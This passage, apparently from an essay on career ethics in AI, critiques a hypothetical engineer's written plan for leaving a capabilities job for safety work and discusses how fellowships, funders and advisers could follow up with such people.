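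> Today I think there is a 20% chance that AI causes a catastrophe, mainly because nobody can reliably check the aims of a system more capable than its testers. On Saturday 3 July 2027, I will meet Tom, show him this page and tell him how I have spent my time. If I lose my day with the safety team for two months in a row, I will ask for it back in writing. If I don't have it back a month later, I will start applying for safety jobs. If the company releases a model without the tests required by today's version of its safety policy, I will start applying that week. By December 2027 I will have $60,000 in cash, enough to live on for twelve months. On Saturday 15 January 2028, I will apply to three safety organisations and ask our safety team about a transfer. I will cancel this plan only after explaining to Tom which argument changed my mind.

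The July review could easily achieve nothing. Nadia may be busy with a launch and postpone it, or she and Tom may agree over lunch that things are going well. The January date is stronger because it requires her to act however she feels about her job. It falls four days after the first quarter of her shares would normally vest, which removes one excuse for waiting. But another batch will vest every month after that, and every employer may turn her down. Hiring can also take eight months, so she might not start until autumn 2028. If she expects AI to automate most research in 2027, she should apply much earlier and accept losing the shares.

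The situation Nadia wants to guard against can arise without clearly meeting her conditions for leaving. Her day with the safety team might shrink to an afternoon, then to a meeting. A company can also change its safety policy before it releases the model. Carlsmith mentions complaints that Anthropic weakened its policy, including one about security rules that no longer covered employees with access to the model's weights. He hadn't looked into the details and thought the changes might have been reasonable. Nadia's condition refers to the policy as it stands on the day she writes, which makes later changes easier to notice, but a junior engineer may never learn whether the company ran every test.

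Tom may move abroad, join the company himself or be too kind to press her. He may also be biased in the other direction, because his job depends on people thinking AI is dangerous. Confidentiality is a harder problem, because if an unreleased result changes Nadia's mind, she can't show it to him. She could also name a second person who is allowed to hear the evidence, perhaps someone on the company's safety team, though that person would share her employer.

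The savings target is enough only if her spending stays the same. If it rises to $8,000 a month, $60,000 will last seven and a half months instead of twelve. She should recalculate the target at each review and keep the money out of her employer's shares, which could fall just when she wants to leave.

The last line allows her to stay if she discovers good evidence that the danger is small, because she shouldn't have to leave over a page she wrote when she knew less. But having to explain the evidence to Tom gives her a chance to notice if she has none. She could still find a convenient argument that satisfies them both, and no written plan can prevent that.

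### What programmes ask and whether anyone follows up

Fellowships and funders could take some of these precautions on applicants' behalf by asking them what they would do if they couldn't find a safety job, or whether they plan to take a capabilities job first. None seems to publish such a question. MATS asks applicants about their experience, which would show past capabilities work but not future plans. Anthropic reportedly asks interviewees about its shares becoming worthless, but that tests loyalty to the company's mission, not willingness to leave.

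Asking applicants would probably screen out few people, since they can guess which answer a safety programme wants. A funder could instead require grant recipients to repay the money if they took a capabilities job within two years. This would make the grant a commitment device, but the funder would have to decide which jobs counted. The rule would also be hardest on people who had been rejected from every safety job they applied for.

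Following up with people later looks more promising, and MATS already surveys its former fellows. The 80,000 Hours guide invites people considering jobs at AI companies to ask for individual advice, but it doesn't report what happened to those who took such jobs or whether advisers check on them.

A message from 80,000 Hours helped prompt Joseph to move to safety sooner, though he is only one case. If a client plans to switch in January 2028, an adviser can set a reminder to write to them that week. This would take a few minutes and might reach the client just as they were about to put off the switch.
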